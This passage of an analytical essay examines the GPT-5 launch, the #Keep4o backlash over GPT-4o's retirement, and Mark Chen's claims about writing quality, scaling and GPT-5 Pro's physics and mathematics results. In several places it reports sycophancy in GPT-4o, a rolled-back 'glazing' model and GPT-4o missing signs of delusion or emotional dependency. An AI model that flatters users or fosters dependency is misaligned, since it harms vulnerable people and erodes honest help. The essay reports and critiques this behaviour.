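Those who see the revolt as a sign of harmful attachment can point to how people described GPT-4o. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) analysed 1,482 posts from the #Keep4o campaign and found signs of a personal bond in about 27 per cent, while 13 per cent mentioned practical dependence, such as relying on GPT-4o for work. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) argues that people who treat a model as a partner experience its replacement as the end of a relationship, and that their resistance may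 keep such models in service longer than is technically sensible. Shortly before the launch of GPT-5, OpenAI had acknowledged that GPT-4o sometimes failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency. If the people most at risk are also the most determined to keep the model, their protests are a poor reason to keep it.

But attachment need not be harmful, and much of the campaign was about something else. If the 93 posts that contained both a personal bond and practical dependence are counted only once, about two thirds of the 1,482 posts contained neither. The sample also came from a campaign to save one model, so it cannot show how common attachment was among ChatGPT users as a whole.

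Other users thought GPT-5 was worse at what they used ChatGPT for. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (2026) paraphrases a Reddit post by someone who had used GPT-4o to critique fiction. The poster said that GPT-4o had noticed irony and symbolism without being asked, whereas GPT-5 made things up and pretended to have read the story. A commenter whom Willison quoted relied on GPT-4o for creative collaboration, roleplay and "emotional nuance", and did not need a professional coding model. The router made such losses harder to judge. "When routing hits, it feels like magic. When it whiffs, it feels broken," the software entrepreneur Anand Chowdhary told Goldman (2025), in *GPT-5's model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI*.

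These complaints are hard to reconcile with what Chen had said on launch day. He told Berman in *Mark Chen* that a model "has to pass the vibe check" before release. He meant this as a general rule, but added that OpenAI had "struck a good balance here". He also predicted that users would notice better creative writing, and told TBPN that GPT-5 surpassed GPT-4.5 even in this area.

Chen had some support on writing. Platformer thought GPT-5 was clearly better than earlier OpenAI models at creative work. Elsewhere in *GPT-5s Are Alive*, Mowshowitz listed writing among its main gains, though he found the fast model "not much better than GPT-4o" apart from its personality and reduced sycophancy. A model can write better prose in general and still be worse for someone's roleplay or half-finished novel. Chen was also comparing GPT-5 with GPT-4.5, while most of the protest was about GPT-4o.

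In the "vibe check", experienced model designers at OpenAI judge a model partly by how well it fits the Model Spec, the company's published rules for its models' behaviour. Those rules discourage sycophancy, so a tester could easily have seen GPT-5's restraint as an improvement where a devoted user of GPT-4o felt a loss. The testers' unease in April had been a better guide than users' ratings, but they approved GPT-5 in August without warning OpenAI of how users would react.

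The simplest explanation for the revolt is that OpenAI took away a product people were using without warning them. Platformer argued that users should have at least several months to switch models, and compared the launch with Anthropic's retirement of three Claude 3 models, which Anthropic announced in May and shut off two months later. About 200 people then held a mock funeral in San Francisco. They were clearly attached to the models, but they had had time to prepare, and nothing like the GPT-5 revolt followed. Claude had far fewer users than ChatGPT, so the comparison is only suggestive.

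The lack of notice best explains why so many people got angry so quickly, because it hurt people who loved GPT-4o, people who needed it for work and people who just wanted to choose. "I want to be able to pick who I talk to," one #Keep4o user wrote. It was also the easiest fault for OpenAI to avoid, since the company was still running GPT-4o for programmers.

Advance notice would not have satisfied everyone, however. OpenAI warned users before it retired GPT-4o in 2026 and offered warmer replacements, but *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports that users still described the newer models as "cold" and "soulless", a charge the study disputes. For this smaller group, attachment to GPT-4o seems to have been the main cause of the complaints. Casey Fiesler, a professor whose comments Willison reported, said that a chatbot should be more careful with people who lean on it for personal advice,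 but that suddenly taking that support away can hurt them too.

### "Really world negative"

Chen spoke about attachment more directly that September, at a summit held by the investment firm Anti Fund. In *Leaked AI secrets at Anti Fund Summit* (2025), a recording published on 22 September, someone asked him whether people would fall in love with their AI. He replied that it was "very much already happening", and that even if only half a percent of users became really attached, that was "still a lot of people".

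Chen used half a percent as an illustration, not a measurement. ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users in August, so half a percent would be 3.5 million people. Altman had told reporters that "way under" 1 per cent of users had unhealthy relationships with the chatbot. That is compatible with Chen's figure, but Altman was stressing how small the share was, while Chen was stressing how many people it represented. For a product of ChatGPT's size, the number of people is more useful than the percentage.

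He also said that a company that optimised its model to make people feel connected to it would have "a great business", but that the effect would probably be "really world negative". Later in the session he said that OpenAI could have gained many users with a "glazing" (slang for flattering) model, but had rolled it back because it did not want to cause a mental health crisis. The rollback in April supports his account, although OpenAI had first released the model because users in a trial liked it.

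These remarks are harder to reconcile with the return of GPT-4o. In OpenAI's own test, it was nearly three times as sycophantic as the fast model that had replaced it, and the users who got it back were paying subscribers, who could cancel. Still, Chen had condemned building a product to maximise attachment, which is different from keeping an existing one available to people who already depend on it. The restored model was also no longer the default, so new users were less likely to become attached to it.

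Bringing GPT-4o back was therefore consistent with Chen's principle if the aim was to let people leave it gradually. OpenAI gave a similar reason in January 2026, saying that some users had needed more time to move their work to newer models. But Altman had promised on Reddit that OpenAI would "watch usage to determine how long to support it". The day before Altman's post, Chen had told TBPN that usage should be a by-product.

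## How Chen later answered the disappointment

Bringing back GPT-4o did nothing to satisfy critics who thought GPT-5 was too small an advance. On launch day, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wrote in *GPT-5 hot take* that the model was "not the huge leap forward people long expected". Two days later, in *GPT-5*, he called it "overdue, overhyped and underwhelming". The computer scientist Cal Newport, in *What if AI Doesn’t Get Much Better Than This?*, thought the model was slightly better than earlier ones for some uses and worse for others.

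Marcus also suggested that "perhaps scaling is not in fact all you need". AI companies had improved their models largely by scaling, which means building bigger models and training them on more data with more computing power. Fortune (2025) quoted the AI researcher Aiden Chaoyang He, who argued that OpenAI had resorted to a router because it could not train a single super-large model. Robert Nishihara, co-founder of the AI company Anyscale, told the magazine that scaling was still progressing but that it was hard to build one model that was best at everything.

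Users could judge for themselves whether the product had improved much, but GPT-5 was a poor test of whether scaling had stopped producing gains. OpenAI had to make the model fast and cheap enough for free users, so it did not show what the largest model the company could train would do.

### Gains that most people would not notice

In October 2025, Chen told WIRED that people who are not strong at mathematics would not notice a model's rise from the top 200 to the top five in Olympiad-type contests. He was probably thinking of programming contests. In *How OpenAI Shapes Its Research And What's Next*, recorded a few weeks later, he was plainly talking about competitive programming when he said that OpenAI's models had gone from "hundredth place last year to top five this year". He described progress at the International Mathematical Olympiad in terms of medals, from roughly a bronze to a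 gold.

Neither result can be credited straightforwardly to GPT-5. Team members told Scientific American that OpenAI's gold in mathematics came from a model they began preparing only a few months before the contest. When discussing the programming result, Chen referred only to "the models". The contests show how fast OpenAI's research was moving that summer, but they do not measure what ChatGPT's users received in August.

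Still, he had a point about what people can notice. Someone who cannot solve an Olympiad problem cannot easily tell a very good solver from an excellent one. The physicist Alex Lupsasca made the same argument in *Doing Vibe Physics*, a Latent Space podcast interview. He recalled people complaining that GPT-5 was no better at writing email, and wondered how much better a model could get at that.

But many of the disappointed users were judging things they knew well, such as their own fiction. Chen gave a more convincing explanation in June 2026, in the video interview *OpenAI’s Research Playbook (2026)*. He said reinforcement learning works best where an answer is clearly right or wrong, as in mathematics and computer science. It is hardest to apply in fields like creative writing, where two experts can disagree completely about the same piece. A model trained this way could improve a great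 deal in mathematics and barely at all in the work many people use it for. Chen conceded more to the critics with this explanation than with his remark to WIRED, and it fits poorly with his launch-day promise of better creative writing.

### "Bring reasoning into the mainstream"

In *From Vibe Coding to Vibe Researching (2025)*, an interview published on 25 September, the investment firm a16z asked Chen directly how the launch had gone. He replied that GPT-5 was "really our attempt to bring reasoning into the mainstream" and repeated that OpenAI wanted to spare users from having to choose a mode. He explained the purpose of the launch but did not mention the broken router, the protests or the return of the model menu.

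Chen, Pachocki and two a16z partners took part, but the transcript labels only two speakers, so it sometimes attributes Pachocki's words to someone else. The line about the mainstream is very probably Chen's, since it repeats his argument from launch day. The next answer, about benchmarks, could be Chen's or Pachocki's.

An interviewer noted that some of the launch scores had risen only from 98 to 99 per cent. Chen replied that OpenAI's usual tests were close to saturated, meaning that models already scored near the maximum, and that going from 96 to 98 per cent was not very important. He said reinforcement learning had also changed what a score meant, because OpenAI could now train a model to be an expert in one field, and that model might do extremely well on a test without being as good at other things. He wanted to judge future models by whether they discovered anything new and did economically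 relevant work.

Saturation is a fair explanation for the tests with scores near 100 per cent, but it does not explain GPT-5's narrow lead in coding or its low score on the harder ARC-AGI puzzles. The point about specialised training also weakens the case for judging models by contests. In another answer, the speaker, probably Chen, called contests "real world markers for success in future research" because many of the best researchers had done well in them. That may be true of people, who usually bring broad abilities to a contest, but a model trained hard on similar problems might lack those abilities.

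Discovery is a better test in principle, because nobody can train a model on an answer that does not yet exist. But discoveries are rare and hard to count, so a company can choose its best examples.

### The physicist and the black hole

Chen's favourite example was a physicist friend he met about three days after the launch. The friend thought AI models were "cute but not super useful", so Chen challenged him to try something ambitious with GPT-5 Pro. Chen said in *How OpenAI Shapes Its Research And What's Next* that the friend put in his latest paper and the model "thought for 30 minutes and just got it". He compared the friend's reaction to that of Lee Sedol, the Go champion who lost to the program AlphaGo in 2016. He had said earlier, in *Leaked AI secrets at Anti Fund Summit*, that the model "just solved the whole thing".

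The friend was almost certainly Lupsasca, a black hole theorist at Vanderbilt University. His own account appears in a collection of case studies by Bubeck, Coester and colleagues (2025), *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5*. He did not give the model his paper, which would have contained the answer. He gave it an equation from the paper, for waves around a rotating black hole that do not change with time:

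∂r[Δ ∂rψ] + ∂x[(1 − x²) ∂xψ] = 0, where Δ = r² − 2Mr + a²

Here ψ is the wave, r is a measure of distance from the black hole, x is the cosine of the angle from its axis, M is its mass and a describes its rotation. Lupsasca asked for the equation's symmetries, the transformations that turn one solution into another. He had recently found three surprising symmetries, which help explain why a steady tidal pull does not deform a black hole.

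GPT-5 Pro thought for 5 minutes and 13 seconds and wrongly answered that there were no symmetries beyond trivial ones. Lupsasca started a new conversation with an easier problem, the same equation in empty, flat space, with M and a set to zero. The model solved that in 10 minutes and 27 seconds. He then repeated the original question, and the model gave all three symmetries correctly after 18 minutes and 9 seconds. The two successful steps took just under 29 minutes, which fits Chen's "30 minutes".

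The easier problem was a substantial hint. Replacing r and x with z = (r − M)x and ρ = √(Δ(1 − x²)) turns the black hole equation into the flat-space one, so both have the same symmetries in different coordinates. The model still had to find that connection or reach the answer another way, and Bubeck and colleagues suggest a change of coordinates as one possible route. The work was impressive, but Lupsasca already knew that the symmetries existed, and a physicist who didn't might have believed the first answer and stopped.

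According to Latent Space, Chen got Lupsasca to try a warm-up problem after the model failed. Chen therefore knew about the failure, but he left it out both times. OpenAI's *How Alex Lupsasca learned to trust AI for real physics* (2026) also omits it, mentioning only the 18 minutes and "minimal guidance". Lupsasca was more candid when he announced on X that he was joining OpenAI, writing that the model was "not flawless" and needed the flat-space problem first.

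He was an outsider when he ran the test, but he had joined the company by the time he published the details. Axios' *OpenAI hires black hole physicist in broader science push* (2025) reported in October that he was the first person to join the company's new science team. The three symmetries are correct regardless of who employs him, but his view of what they mean for physics is no longer independent.

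One success like this shows that GPT-5 Pro could do research-level mathematics with an expert's help, but not how often it would succeed or how many failures went unreported. Another case in the same collection is a little less open to that kind of selection. Sébastien Bubeck, who had presented the work on synthetic data at the launch, gave GPT-5 Pro the first version of a recent paper on gradient descent, a standard method for finding the lowest point of a function by repeatedly stepping downhill. The paper examined how large the steps could be while ensuring that each brought no more improvement than the last. It proved that this was guaranteed for any step size up to 1/L, where L measures how sharply the slope can change, and that no such guarantee was possible above 1.75/L.

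GPT-5 Pro raised the proven limit to 1.5/L in under 18 minutes. Bubeck checked the proof and checked that the model had not searched the web. A later version of the paper had already raised the limit to 1.75/L, so this was not a new record. Bubeck thought some experts could have matched the result in hours, but that most would have needed a few days. He works for OpenAI, but this was the first paper he had tried the experiment on, so he had not selected it after a series of failures.

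Chen called GPT-5 Pro an "inflection point in frontier research". Someone in the a16z interview, almost certainly Pachocki, called GPT-5 a definite improvement on o3 but placed the decisive moment earlier, at o3, when reasoning models became useful to him every day, especially for working through formulas. In late 2025 Chen also said that models got close to the best solution to his favourite puzzle, but that none he had tried had quite found it. The puzzle is to generate a random number from 42 equally likely possibilities, using as few calls as possible to generators that each choose from a smaller, prime number of possibilities.

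Most users did not have GPT-5 Pro, so the physicist's story is better evidence against the claim that AI had stalled than against the complaint that ChatGPT had barely improved.

### Half a year of work on pre-training

Chen spoke to Core Memory a few days after Google released Gemini 3 in November 2025. He called Gemini 3 "a pretty good model" and said OpenAI had unreleased models of the same standard. He said that he and Pachocki had spent the previous half year "supercharging" pre-training and "building that muscle", and that OpenAI could now "easily" compete with Gemini 3 in pre-training.

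The work began about May 2025, half a year before that interview and before GPT-5 came out, so it was not a response to the model's critics. But the need for it suggests that OpenAI's pre-training had not been strong. Brockman attributed GPT-5's gains to reinforcement learning, and together the two accounts suggest that pre-training had contributed less to GPT-5 than to earlier models. The critics were right that this older source of progress had weakened at OpenAI.

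According to the investor Tunguz, Oriol Vinyals of Google DeepMind credited Gemini 3's improvement to better pre-training and post-training, and saw "no walls in sight". Vinyals was promoting his own company's model, but if Google was still making large gains from pre-training, OpenAI's difficulties may have had more to do with its own priorities than with a general limit on the method.

In *OpenAI’s Research Playbook*, Chen rejected the idea that "pre-training is dead". He said people had announced its end many times, and each time better engineering or a new idea had overcome the obstacle. Scaling laws describe how a model's prediction errors fall as it gets more computing power and data. Chen said these laws had held for almost ten orders of magnitude, a factor of about ten billion, and he saw no reason for them to stop.

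That record supports him, although a steady fall in prediction errors may not feel like progress to someone using a chatbot. But if scaling keeps needing new ideas to get past each obstacle, Marcus is still partly right that it is not "all you need".

### Results from later models

In March 2026, Chen appeared with the mathematician Terence Tao in OpenAI's *Event Replay* (2026). The moderator recalled that a year earlier Tao had compared OpenAI's models to a very ineffective graduate student. Chen did not blame him, and said that this was "largely the state that we were in back then". Chen was describing the models before GPT-5. Since then, he said, the models had made fewer mistakes and could work alone for longer, and OpenAI had "run out of these human-written benchmarks".

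Tao was more measured. He said AI tools had solved perhaps 20 or 30 of the problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős with fairly little human supervision, but mostly ones that few people had worked on. The tools had not yet helped much with problems that mathematicians had already studied a lot. He used AI for literature searches, plots and routine proofs, but did not yet find it useful for the deepest part of his work.

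In physics, Lupsasca's former doctoral adviser at Harvard, Andrew Strominger, had spent more than a year with colleagues on a formula for certain interactions between gluons, the particles that bind quarks together. One of its key equations was a sum of 32 complicated terms. According to Latent Space, ChatGPT found a simple version before Strominger landed for a visit to OpenAI, and then proved it with a technique the physicists did not know. The team next asked it to do the same for gravitons, the hypothetical particles of gravity. It produced 110 pages of calculations in about a day, and the physicists spent three weeks checking them.

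By June, Chen was saying that it was "no longer a surprise" when models found new theorems. These results support his view that reasoning models would become useful for research, and they are strong evidence against the idea that progress had stopped in August 2025. They do less to vindicate the original GPT-5, because the gluon and graviton results came from its successors, after further training. The model released at launch had shown only the beginnings of this research ability, mostly in its most expensive version.
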